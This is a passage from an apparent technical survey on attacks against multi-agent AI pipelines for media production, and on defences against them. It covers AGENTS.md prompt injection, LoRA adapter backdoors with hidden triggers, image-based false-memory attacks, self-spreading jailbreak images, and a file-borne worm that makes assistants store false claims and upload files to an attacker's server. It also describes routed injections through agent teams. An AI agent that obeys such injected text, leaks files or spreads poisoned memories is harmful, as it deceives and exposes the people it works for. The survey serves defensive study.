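OpenAI's reply is mostly right for this demonstration. A library that can write AGENTS.md can also edit the program directly, so the attacker gains little extra access. The agent does help the attacker somewhat, because it can fit a change to code the attacker has never seen and present it as work the developer requested. Still, anyone who compared the old and new versions line by line would have seen the delay.

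The reply is much weaker when the instruction file arrives without a compromised library. Backslash Security, a company that sells protection for software development, describes injection through an AGENTS.md file in someone else's project. The attacker doesn't need to have code running already, only for an agent to open the folder. In the OpenClaw case, the attacker used an image and a message to overwrite the instruction file, also without a malicious library. Media companies regularly accept whole folders from outside. A supplier's 3D scene might arrive with textures, notes and an AGENTS.md file, which an agent could load just by starting work in that folder.

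### Adapters with hidden triggers

Most adapters for image models use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The base model's parameters stay fixed, and the adapter adds a correction to some of its layers. If *W* is the table of numbers in one layer, the adapted layer uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables that take up far less space than *W*. The files are small and easy to share. According to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found in June 2026 that more than 70% of 10,000 image-generation models it examined were based on LoRA.

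In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that makes an image model draw a cat for "a photo of a cool car" but still a car for "a photo of a car". The hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, and the word that activates it, "cool", is its *trigger*. Ordinary training on mislabelled pictures produced the attacker's image in only about 5% of attempts. This is because the model encodes the two prompts almost identically, and it is hard to train a small adapter to give conflicting outputs for them.

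Their method, MasqLoRA, therefore changes the way the model represents the trigger word. It adds this penalty during training:

penalty = (1 − *s*ₚ)² + (1 + *s*ₙ)²

Here *s*ₚ measures how similar the representation of the trigger, "cool", is to that of the attacker's target, "cat", and *s*ₙ measures its similarity to that of the normal subject, "car". Both range from −1 to 1, so the penalty is lowest when the trigger's representation matches that of "cat" and is as unlike that of "car" as possible, which in effect makes "cool" a synonym for "cat".

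The experiments covered three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary images for each. The attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. Without the trigger, the adapter's pictures matched their prompts almost as well as those of a clean adapter, scoring 31.42 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared with 32.36 for the clean one. A producer who tested the adapter on a few ordinary prompts would probably notice nothing wrong.

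A second test used adapters for artistic styles, with "high-quality" as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 75.1% to 88.1% of cases across six styles and six types of disturbing content, including nudity and gore. A studio would discover this backdoor quickly because many people habitually add "high-quality" to their prompts. A backdoor triggered by something like the name of next year's product could stay hidden until that product's campaign began.

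The samples are large and the comparison with ordinary poisoned training is useful, but the object test covers one subject, one trigger phrase and two fairly old models. In a separate test reported in *LoRango* (2026), MasqLoRA succeeded in 90.3% of cases on SDXL, but in only 20% on SD3 and 25% on FLUX, two newer models tested with 20 images each. Lyu and colleagues' figures therefore shouldn't be applied to every current image generator.

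*LoRango* also presents an attack that splits the backdoor between two adapters. Each adapter works as advertised, but together they produce the attacker's image in 98.7% of cases on SDXL and 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either adapter alone produces it in less than 5% of cases. The attack also worked in most of the small tests on SD3 and FLUX. A studio that combines a product adapter with a style adapter could miss the backdoor if it only tested them separately, although the attacker would have to get the studio to load the matching pair.

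Liu and Zhang's scanner looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger, by measuring how strongly an adapter reacts to every word and word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In a test on 840 backdoored and 840 benign adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it caught 96.55% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the benign ones. At those rates, if one of 1,000 adapters had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about 110 adapters, nearly all of them harmless.

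That is still manageable for a studio with a few dozen adapters. The scanner also ranks the suspicious words, and in 99.4% of cases a real trigger was among the top five, so an employee can generate images with those words and look at the results. The method would probably miss *LoRango*'s attack, which has no trigger word.

### Defences and what they leave open

**Allow-lists** restrict a pipeline to approved add-ons, models and commands. They would block an unknown add-on like the fake performance monitor, as long as the attacker can't change the list or bypass the installer. The check must also cover everything that comes with an approved item. Snyk found that ComfyUI-Manager checked a requested add-on against its approved list but didn't check the extra packages named in the request. An attacker could therefore request an approved add-on and attach a malicious package. The developers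 fixed this by checking the packages too.

An approved component can also have a flaw. JVN (2026), a Japanese database of software vulnerabilities, lists one in the add-on ComfyUI-Easy-Use that an attacker can exploit without logging in. Even ComfyUI's standard image-loading node had a serious flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56673* (2026) explains that, before version 0.28.0, a prepared workflow could use the node to extract image files from elsewhere on the computer. In a studio, those might be stills from an unreleased film. After its import flaw, Flowise tried restricting commands to an allow-list, but the researchers who had found the flaw said attackers could bypass the list using permitted commands.

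**Pinned versions** keep a pipeline on the exact copy of a component that someone has reviewed, so later changes to an add-on don't reach it. According to The Hacker News, the ComfyUI attacker changed the malicious package on April 2, 2026 to download a different file, then reversed the change within a week. A pin protects against such switches only if it identifies the exact contents, for example by a hash, because an author can reuse a version number. Pinning also does not help if the reviewed copy was already malicious.

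Pinning a library to an old version also keeps that version's flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in diffusers, a library that many programs use to load image models. Its safeguard was meant to stop a downloaded model from running unapproved code, but the library checked the files and loaded them in separate steps. In one attack, a model's owner could change its configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws in May 2026, so a pipeline pinned to an older version may still have them. Pinning the model's files would probably prevent a change between the steps, but the library still needs the update.

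**Safe file formats** remove the ability to run code. Safetensors, a common replacement for pickle, stores arrays of numbers with a short description of them, so a program can load the model without executing anything from the file. For 3D work, a studio can ask suppliers for plain geometry and textures instead of full project files, but it then loses the scripts that make a character easy to animate. Neither choice removes a backdoor from an adapter, because the harmful behaviour is in the numbers, which a safe format preserves.

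**Sandboxed rendering** runs rendering jobs in an isolated environment with limited access to files and no network access. It would have stopped most of the ComfyUI campaign, because the attackers needed to download malware and contact mining services. NVIDIA's security testers consider limits on outgoing connections mandatory for agents, partly because people who have to approve every action start approving them without looking.

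The sandbox must also contain as few secrets as possible. When Snyk ran its own code on the hosting service ComfyDeploy, it found working Amazon cloud keys inside the isolated environment. ComfyDeploy then revoked them. Keeping the sandbox offline is harder if the Generator calls a commercial video model over the internet. One solution is to have a separate program make those calls, to approved addresses only, while ComfyUI and Blender stay offline.

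Isolating a system can't make its output trustworthy. In NVIDIA's Codex test, the agent had no internet access, but the harmful change still left the environment in the finished work. A render server also has to export its results, and a poisoned clip or workflow that it writes to the asset library can affect every agent that later opens it.

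## How poisoned assets persist and spread

A file in the asset library can do damage without running code or containing instructions for an agent. Suppose the supplier's photograph shows last year's camera, its caption gives a battery life of 20 hours instead of 12, and its licence field permits worldwide advertising although the photographer agreed to its use in only one country. Intake, the Writer and the Generator process the file as usual and produce a false advertisement that the brand has no right to show outside that country.

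In this form of poisoning, the fault is in the material the models work from. It involves no prompt injection and leaves the models unchanged, whereas *poisoning* in machine learning often means tampering with a model's training data.

Prompt injection works only if a model follows the attacker's text, so developers can train models to ignore such instructions and use filters to detect sentences that read like commands. Neither defense helps against a false battery life figure, because it looks just like a true one and copying such figures into captions is part of the agent's task.

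An injected instruction may tell an agent to store a false claim, which can keep misleading agents after the instruction has disappeared.

### Faults that new assets inherit

A fault spreads by *derivation* when an agent makes new assets from a faulty one. For example, a clip may show the wrong lens because the keyframe it was made from did. It spreads by *transmission* when an agent copies the harmful content into a memory or another asset, even one otherwise unrelated to the original.

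*Reach* measures how far derivation can carry a fault. It is the number of assets derived from a given asset, directly or through intermediate steps. In the camera campaign, the photograph leads to one product sheet, 12 keyframes, 12 clips and 3 cuts:

reach of the photograph = 1 + 12 + 12 + 3 = 28

The product sheet has a reach of 27. A keyframe has a reach of at most 4, because it feeds one clip and that clip can appear in all three cuts. A finished cut has a reach of 0 until somebody reuses it. Checking a file takes about the same effort at any stage, but a check at Intake protects far more assets than one just before the edit.

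Reach also grows over time. If the agency makes a second campaign of the same size from the same product sheet, the photograph's reach rises by 27 assets, to 55. In FilmWorld, a swapped reference image would gain reach with every shot that reuses it. Replacing the faulty photograph later doesn't repair the keyframes and clips made from it, because each is a separate file. Recovery includes finding and restoring those files.

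The number is an upper limit on how many assets inherit the damage. An outdated lens might show in nearly every keyframe, while a false battery life matters only in the product sheet and in cuts that mention it. An error that reaches few assets can still be expensive. A music track is used only in the three cuts, but if its licence field is false, the brand may have to withdraw all of them.

### False memories from altered pictures

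Reach misses faults that spread through an agent's memory. Suppose the Writer saves the 20-hour figure in its notes on the brand's products. Two months later, it writes an advertisement for a camera bag and promises 20 hours of shooting. The Writer didn't use the photograph or the product sheet to make this advertisement, so a count of derived assets omits it unless the pipeline also recorded which memories the Writer had read.

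*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, July 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a false memory with a picture alone. The target is an agent with a long-term memory of text and images. The memory software stores each entry with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question, fetches the three entries whose embeddings are closest to it, and gives them to the model as a record of the past.

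The LUCID attack changes each colour value in an image by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, which its designers consider imperceptible. The image contains no commands, but the changes move its embedding towards that of a different picture, so the agent may remember a healthy meal as a fatty one. The attacker can't see the agent's model, its memory or the conversation, so they prepare the image using three public image encoders.

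The researchers tried this in two situations. In one, they altered a picture in a conversation whose text already described the real scene. In the other, the altered picture introduced a new subject, so nothing in the memory could contradict it. They call the second attack "memory injection", although it involves no prompt injection.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the first attack produced an answer resembling the attacker's picture in 61.6% of cases, on average across five memory systems. The second made the agent repeat the planted claim in 58.4% of cases. Both rates ranged from about 37% to 82% across systems. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested the first situation without the disguise, openly replacing the original with the attacker's picture. This succeeded in 67.9% of cases, only 6.3 percentage points more than the disguised attack. The published GPT-4o rates for the second attack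 are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each memory system was tested on only 16 questions, too few to rank the five systems with confidence.

In the first situation, the surrounding text gave some protection because the agent could often answer correctly from it even after fetching the altered picture. Full, independently written descriptions might protect an asset library in a similar way. The second attack barely affected answers to unrelated questions, so routine tests of answer quality would probably not reveal it unless a question brought up the false memory.

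Defences that changed the image worked best. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, blurring each picture before the model described it reduced the average attack success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and strong JPEG compression reduced it to 18.8%. A second language model that inspected the descriptions before storage had no effect, because a false description of a meal is as fluent as a true one and this model had no access to the real scene. Another filter rejected 17 of 20 planted descriptions but clearly protected only one of four memory systems, since others could still find the entry through the text around it.

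An asset library could write an image's search description from a blurred copy and keep the sharp original for the Generator. The Generator would still work from the altered file, and the experiments don't show how that file would affect an image generator's output. They also cover only one agent's memory at a time and don't test whether the false memory reaches a second agent.

### An equation for spread between agents

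The best-known model of such spread is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated large groups of agents that exchange images. Each agent had an album of 10 images, and each new image replaced the oldest. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the image in its own album.

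The attacker altered one image so that an agent with it in its album would choose it whatever the topic. The image would also make both that agent and the one answering it produce a harmful sentence the attacker had picked in advance. The answering agent then had the image too, and could pass it on in the next round.

Let *c*ₜ be the share of agents that carry the image in round *t*. The infection rate *β* is the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects a clean partner. The recovery rate *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. For a large group, the share in the next round is

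*c*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *γ*)*c*ₜ + ½*βc*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ)

The first term counts carriers that keep the image, and the second counts new carriers. In a random pair, the chance that a carrier asks and a clean agent answers is *c*ₜ(1 − *c*ₜ). The second term includes a factor of one half because there are half as many pairs as agents.

Early on, almost every agent is clean, so 1 − *c*ₜ is close to 1. Each round then adds about ½*βc*ₜ carriers and removes *γc*ₜ. The image spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss, which gives the threshold

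*β* > 2*γ*

When the infection rate *β* is more than twice the recovery rate *γ*, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. With an infection rate of 0.8 and a recovery rate of 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. At the same infection rate, the image dies out if the recovery rate is 0.4 or higher.

In one set of runs, Gu and colleagues put the image into the album of one of 256 agents and gave the agents varied roles. About 17% of the agents had produced the attacker's exact sentence at least once by round 8, 89% by round 16, and 99.5% by round 24. In a simulation of a million agents, the attack needed 27 to 31 rounds to reach nearly all of them, but 1,024 were infected at the start. The equation also implies that size gives little protection. If every contact infects and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 rounds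 longer than infecting a million.

In some failed attacks that used weaker alterations, the image kept passing from album to album, but the agents stopped producing the harmful sentence. An asset library could similarly fill with copies of a planted image while the finished pieces still looked right.

Several of the assumptions fail in a directed pipeline like the one for the camera. Work passes from Intake towards the Publisher, not between agents that meet at random. A faulty photograph at Intake can therefore affect every later step, while a fault that the Editor introduces reaches only the Reviewer and the Publisher during that job. A single figure for the share of infected agents doesn't capture this difference, and averages mean little with only six agents.

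Most of the simulations also gave every agent the same model. In a group split evenly between two models, the attack still infected almost all agents, but the attacker had prepared the image on both models. A pipeline with models from several vendors would require more preparation, and some of those models might be closed to the attacker. The simulated agents also pass on the same file each time, whereas a Generator draws a new picture, which may not preserve fine alterations in the reference.

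The recovery rate errs in the other direction, because it is higher for the agents' albums than for an asset library. An album of 10 images discards old images, and with albums of only 2 images the attack took several rounds longer to reach 90% of the agents. An asset library keeps its files until someone removes them, so its recovery rate is close to zero. Under the equation, even an image that rarely infects agents would then keep spreading.

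### Finding the image before it spreads

Gu and colleagues left the design of a practical defence open. One later defence, Cowpox, spreads a "cure" image that agents prefer to the harmful one. The share of infected agents eventually falls, but only after the attack has reached nearly all agents. Cured agents also keep choosing the cure image, so their conversations become alike.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) proposes a different approach. Before an agent talks to anyone, it rehearses conversations with itself in the roles of four invented people. A clean agent picks different images for different people and talks about different things, while an infected agent picks the same image for all of them. If both the images and the conversations vary too little, the software treats the agent as infected.

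The software then looks for the cause. If the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the newest image is the likely cause, and the software deletes it along with the latest exchange. Otherwise, the software splits the album in half and repeats the rehearsal with each half. It keeps splitting any half that looks infected until it has a group of three images or fewer, then deletes that group.

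Ma and colleagues tested this on 128 agents over 64 rounds, usually starting with 4 infected. The attack reached every agent without the defence, but with it at most 7 agents (5.47%) ever produced the attacker's content, and in most versions of the attack none did. In the equation's terms, the defence raises the recovery rate and lowers the infection rate enough to stop the spread. The experiment still pairs agents at random and gives all agents in a run the same model, so it adds no evidence that the equation fits a directed pipeline.

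The protection has drawbacks. Rehearsing with four roles doubled the running time. In a separate test with 800 agents, the diagnosis wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of the clean ones. In another test, the deletion step removed 97.7% of the planted images but also 19.4% of the harmless ones. An agency is unlikely to accept losing nearly a fifth of its good reference pictures, though it could move suspicious files to a separate folder instead of deleting them.

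A larger difficulty is that the warning sign is normal in advertising. The Generator should fetch the same product photograph for all 12 keyframes, whatever the shot list asks for. A detector that flags repeated use might flag a correct product reference and miss a poisoned picture that agents use only occasionally. It would need thresholds that distinguish assets that agents should reuse from those they should not.

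### Spread through shared files

Agents in a production pipeline open each other's files, but seldom chat in random pairs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tests whether an attack can spread through shared files alone, using simulations of 36 workplaces and private settings with 3 to 12 people each. Every person had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants exchanged documents, reports and code but couldn't send each other messages, and they acted only when their own users asked them to read, write or edit something.

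At the start, the attacker alters one file. The added text tells the assistant to remember a claim and to pass every file it later writes through an outside web address. The attack then repeats a cycle:

1. An assistant reads the file and saves the claim and the instruction in its memory.
2. Its user later asks for some unrelated document. The assistant writes it, includes the claim and sends the draft to the outside address.
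3. The attacker's server inserts a clean copy of the whole attack text and returns the document.
4. Another person's assistant reads that document and saves the same content.

Each newly infected assistant in the chain counts as one *hop*, starting with the one that read the original file. The claims ranged from a user's supposed preference for Coca-Cola to an order to run the attacker's software repeatedly. All assistants ran in OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in a text file, and each simulation used one model throughout.

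| Model | Assistants that stored the claim | Assistants that also stored enough to spread it | Runs that reached at least 1 hop | Runs that reached at least 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 76% |

The last column understates the risk for the two most vulnerable models, because most of their chains stopped only when the simulation did. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the chance *p* that a chain continues after each hop. The share of runs that reach hop *h* is then

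*S*(*h*) = *S*(1) × *p*ʰ⁻¹

where *S*(1) is the share that reach the first hop. The estimate of *p* was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.98 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 0.71, half of the surviving chains die out every two hops. At 0.98, nearly all of them continue.

The researchers also ran larger simulations with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps. The attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi K2.6 and 90% to 100% with the other two models, in chains of up to eight hops. The paper's conclusion attributes the 60% to 100% range to a single poisoned file, but these runs started with three poisoned files. In the smaller simulations with one poisoned file, the attack reached 38% to 98% of assistants, as shown in the table.

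In these larger simulations, the number of infected assistants grew fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps, instead of exponentially as in *Agent Smith*. The spread was limited mainly by how often clean assistants opened infected files. In the smaller runs, clean assistants that opened an infected file adopted the claim in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files they opened carried the claim.

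The spread was also uneven. In the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. It infected 14 assistants directly and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run, including those that its readers passed on. In a media pipeline, the product sheet and the style guide would be the files most likely to spread an infection this way, since almost every agent opens them.

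Such a file also makes recovery harder. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the next infected document it reads can restore the false claim. A company that resets its agents after an attack but doesn't clean the asset library could have the same problem again within one job.

The false claim often outlasted the instruction. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 98% of assistants stored the claim, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to spread it, because assistants often reworded what they saved. An injection can therefore leave ordinary poisoning behind. A later scan for commands might find nothing, even though the false claim is still in the notes an agent consults for its next script.

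The attack needs an assistant that can send files to a server at an unknown address, so a pipeline that blocks such connections stops this form of the attack. The researchers also describe a version without the server, in which each assistant has to reproduce the full text from memory, but the text loses detail with every hop because assistants summarise and paraphrase it. The server also puts confidential material at risk. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent their files to it, and in a studio those might include unreleased scripts.

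A check before each memory write also looks promising. A standard classifier, used to check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. However, nobody had designed that attack to evade the classifier. The researchers also suggest asking the user before any upload to a new address and screening the most widely shared files first.

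Developing the attack for newer models took many trials. The researchers ran 4,002 trial jobs to find a text that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571, when about a fifth of its runs reached a second hop. They expect a larger budget to succeed there too, which seems plausible given the GPT-5.6 Luna result but is unproven. They also tailored the attack to each model, so the results don't show how far it would get in a pipeline that mixes several.

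In media production, the result applies most directly to text. Scripts, shot lists, product sheets and shared notes like CineCrew's Production Rulebook could all carry a paragraph from one agent to the next. A clip has no obvious place to hold one apart from its metadata and captions.

### Routes through a fixed team

In a pipeline with set roles, an attacker's instruction has to get past particular agents in a particular order. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) first tested two known attacks that had succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts on single agents. In three multi-agent systems, the same attacks never led to a harmful action such as deleting a file. An agent that browsed the web might be deceived, but the command didn't reach the agent that could carry it out.

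The attack plans a route through the agents and wraps the command in several layers, one for each agent on the way. Each layer is worded as a plausible task for that agent. The browsing agent finds what looks like a subtask for its supervisor and passes it on. The supervisor gives the planner a request in the usual form, and the planner hands the final command to the agent that manages files.

The researchers tested this attack on five *topologies*, or patterns of who passes work to whom. It succeeded 40% to 78% of the time, depending on the configuration. The averages below combine results from three software frameworks, three models and two kinds of attacker goal.

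| Topology | How work travels | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | 64% |
| Tree | Down branches from a coordinator | 61% |
| Ring | Around a closed circle | 57% |
| Chain | From each agent to the next | 54% |
| Mesh | Between many pairs of agents | 51% |

The layout had a moderate effect, and the choice of model mattered at least as much. Averaged in the same way, the attack succeeded in 50% of attempts with GPT-4o and 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The camera pipeline is mostly a chain, but it may not benefit much from that layout because its shared library lets a planted note skip most of the links.

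To plan a route, the attacker has to know the agents' roles and how they are connected. Liang and colleagues got this information by adding a short survey to an ordinary request, asking every agent to state its role and its neighbours. The answers let them reconstruct the layouts with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. This method requires submitting requests and seeing the final output, which a customer of a self-service advertising tool can do but a supplier who sends in one photograph usually can't.

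The researchers propose software that compares what a browsing agent saw with what it reported. If the two don't match, the software lowers its trust in the affected agents and restricts their riskiest actions. In a preliminary test, a prototype blocked 94.8% of the attacks.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which tested six agents that analyse financial documents, found lower rates. It tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 prepared texts for each. Instructions placed in documents and other tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents succeeded in 31%. *Cascading* injection, which manipulates the coordinating agent so that one compromised agent affects the whole team, succeeded in 28%. Its three forms were sending tasks to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the combined result (28%) and keeping a compromised job from ending (24%).

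These numbers are compatible with the higher ones for planned routes because the tests differed. Liang and colleagues tailored each attack to its path, while the six-agent test used a fixed set of texts, though its researchers had refined them against the agents. The six-agent test also counted any action outside an agent's permitted role as a success, and it reported the highest rate among three models from 2024. A typical rate for those models would therefore be lower than 28%, but an attacker who knew the team of agents might succeed more often.

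Four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to a reported 4.2%, although the paper's figures for the separate categories average about 3.2%. A monitor for unusual messages between agents was the most effective single measure against cascading attacks, cutting their success rate from 28% to 4.5%.

Signed messages reduced attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks through documents and tool results stayed at 43%. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but not whether its content is true. The intake agent could sign a product sheet with the wrong battery life without detecting the error, and every later agent would verify the signature and use the number.

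None of the six studies in this section, nor any test in the earlier sections, attacks a complete media pipeline, from a supplier's file to a published video. Derivation is the least tested link. The false-memory attack ends with an agent's answer, in *Agent Smith* agents pass the same image around unchanged, and the other attacks on groups of agents spread as text. In a real campaign, the pipeline redraws the reference as a keyframe, animates it and trims the clip. The number of the photograph's 28 derived assets that are wrong depends on how much of the original fault survives each step.

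## Errors without an attacker, and what reviewer agents miss

Honest mistakes enter through the same files as attacks and spread the same way. A photograph of last year's camera leads to the same 28 derived assets whether a hostile supplier planted it or an employee picked the wrong file.

A misread brief can spread just as far. Suppose the client asks for "the new model in black", meaning the colour of the camera, and the Writer plans black-and-white footage. The mistake carries through the shot list into 12 keyframes, even though every later agent does its own job correctly.

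Agents can also overwrite each other's work. Suppose the Writer and the Editor open the product sheet at the same time. The Writer corrects the battery life from 20 hours to 12 and saves. The Editor then adds a note to its older copy and saves that, which restores the incorrect 20-hour figure. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) studied a clash that can occur only when agents read a shared record before writing to it. The rate of this clash was 90% in a shared-workspace scenario and zero in five scenarios without shared state. The library usually prevents such overwrites by rejecting a save if the file has changed since the agent opened it.

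Fan and colleagues warn that fixing one part of a video can disrupt consistency elsewhere. If the Generator corrects a wrong strap in clip 7 by editing the shared reference, clips 8 to 12 get the new strap and clips 1 to 6 keep the old one. In FRAMEWORKERS, Li and colleagues use an evaluator to look for such drift, and the system regenerates any keyframe in which the main character looks very different from the others. This works as long as most of the keyframes are right. If 11 keyframes show last year's camera and one shows the correct model, the system would regenerate the correct one.

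Each rejected clip also requires another render. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failed cases of three agent systems by hand. Running out of permitted rounds accounted for 17.24% of failures in one system, 5.26% in another and none in the third.

A retry limit caps spending, but the system still has to decide what to do with a clip that never passes review. In the procedure that Chen and colleagues published for CineCrew, the last attempt goes into the film anyway. *Any Time, Any Space* (2026) describes a more careful system that decides separately whether a clip is good enough for the film and whether it may update the shared record of the scene. A clip that passes only the film review stays in the film but doesn't influence later shots through that record.

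### GroundShot: checks before a picture becomes a reference

*GroundShot* (Lai, Shao et al., 2026) describes a system that builds its reference library from its own footage. It predicts which shot will show each character, object or location most clearly and tries to generate that shot first, even if it comes late in the story. A vision-language model compares the result with the shot description and existing references, looking for faults such as a missing person or the wrong clothes.

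The software then cuts each character and object out of the frames and scores the crops for sharpness and visibility. It discards any crop that scores below 0.4. The first crop to score at least 0.85 and pass stricter visibility checks becomes the *canonical reference*, the standard for later shots, and no later picture can replace it. Another crop *c* can join as a supplement only if

sim(*c*, *r*\*) ≥ *θ*ᵢ and max sim(*c*, *r*) ≤ *θ*ₐ

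Here sim measures how alike two pictures are, *r*\* is the canonical reference, and *r* is any stored reference. The threshold *θ*ᵢ keeps out pictures that differ too much from *r*\*, and *θ*ₐ keeps out near-duplicates.

Lai and colleagues tested this on 54 scripts with about 300 shots. Their main score measures how well each recurring character or object matches its first clear appearance. GroundShot scored 0.426, compared with 0.346 for the same family of video models working in story order with a frame from the previous shot as the reference. Without protection for the canonical reference, the score fell to 0.375. In a separate survey, 48 people rated character consistency 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the best competing system. The experiments never switched off the quality threshold alone, so they don't show how much of the gain it provides.

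The protection works equally well for a wrong reference. GroundShot can start from user-supplied pictures, and if a picture of last year's camera becomes the canonical reference, the similarity test may reject pictures of the new one. A VLM also compares each object crop with a written description, but this helps only if the description mentions what changed.

If no attempt passes review within the retry limit, GroundShot keeps the one with the highest score, and its published procedure still looks for references in that shot. Only the checks on individual crops then protect the library from a shot that the reviewer rejected.

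### MVAgent: lasting appearance and momentary state

A reference can also be accurate but record something temporary. If the best picture of the camera shows it with a lens cap on, the Generator may draw the cap in every later shot.

*MVAgent* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by storing the two kinds of information separately. A portrait of each character and a list of each setting's fixed elements stay the same throughout the film. After each shot, a VLM called the Observer records where the visible characters ended up, which way they face and what they are doing. Another agent uses this description to prepare the opening of the next shot. A character who sat down in one shot therefore starts the next one seated, even if the script had them standing.

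In side-by-side comparisons, human raters preferred the full system 60.6% of the time over a version that used only portraits, and 58.1% of the time over a version that relied on planned rather than observed states. No preference would give 50%, so the gains are real but modest.

The design also limits how long some mistakes last. If the Observer misreads the position of a hand, the error carries into the next shot, but the system writes a new description after that shot. It does not replace portraits this way, so an error in a portrait persists. *EvoState* (2026), which keeps a similar memory, instructs its model to compare a new entry with the existing ones before creating it. Avoiding duplicates also matters for corrections, because a second entry under another name could keep supplying the old version after someone fixes the first.

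### A taxonomy of failures, and its successors

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, the best-known classification of such errors. MAST draws on 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks. Six experts studied about 150 traces to find the typical failures, and a language model then labelled the full collection.

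MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories. *System design issues* include unclear instructions and missing stopping rules. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers coordination breakdowns, such as one agent ignoring another's input. *Task verification* covers missing or incorrect checks of the result. The five system design modes add up to 44.2%, and the table gives their shares with invented examples from the camera campaign.

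| Failure mode | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | The Generator renders a finished keyframe again |
| Not recognising that a task is complete | 12.4% | The Editor keeps revising an accepted cut |
| Not following the task requirements | 11.8% | The Writer plans 30 seconds for a 15-second slot |
| Losing context | 2.8% | The Editor drops a correction the client made earlier |
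| Not following the assigned role | 1.5% | The Reviewer edits a clip instead of judging it |

The frameworks failed in 41% to 86.7% of tasks. They ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those rates are probably too high for current systems. The same kinds of failure may persist with newer models, since some come from how the team is organised. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, one agent could end a discussion without the chief executive agent's consent. Giving the chief executive agent the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success with the same model.

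MAST also leaves out errors that matter in media production. The concurrency study found none of its read-before-write clashes in the 600 MAST traces it could analyse. Many of the systems in MAST coordinate by messages instead of a shared store, so this result doesn't show that overwriting is rare in general. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. Of these, 63% were of types that have no counterpart in MAST, and failures of tools, interfaces and infrastructure were prominent. A studio could face such a failure if a video service changed its interface the night before a launch. Another successor, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that work for different parties and keep private records, like those of a brand and its outside agency.

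The largest of these later studies, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3,211 debates between agents that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from or correct an error, and in 83.4% there was a problem with how the group reached agreement. Most debates had both problems.

In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. The big difference was that agents held on to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found a similar pattern when it applied MAST to its own agents. Incorrect verification separated failures from successes better than any other failure mode, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash.

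### When two reviewers miss the same fault

These results support checking, but not necessarily adding another agent to do it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agent systems reliable through redundancy and consensus. How well this works depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a faulty clip with probability *p*, and a rejection from either one stops the clip. Their misses are *independent* if knowing that one reviewer missed a fault tells you nothing about the other. The chance that both miss it is then *p*². If they tend to miss the same faults, the misses are *correlated*. With a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones,

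joint miss rate = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

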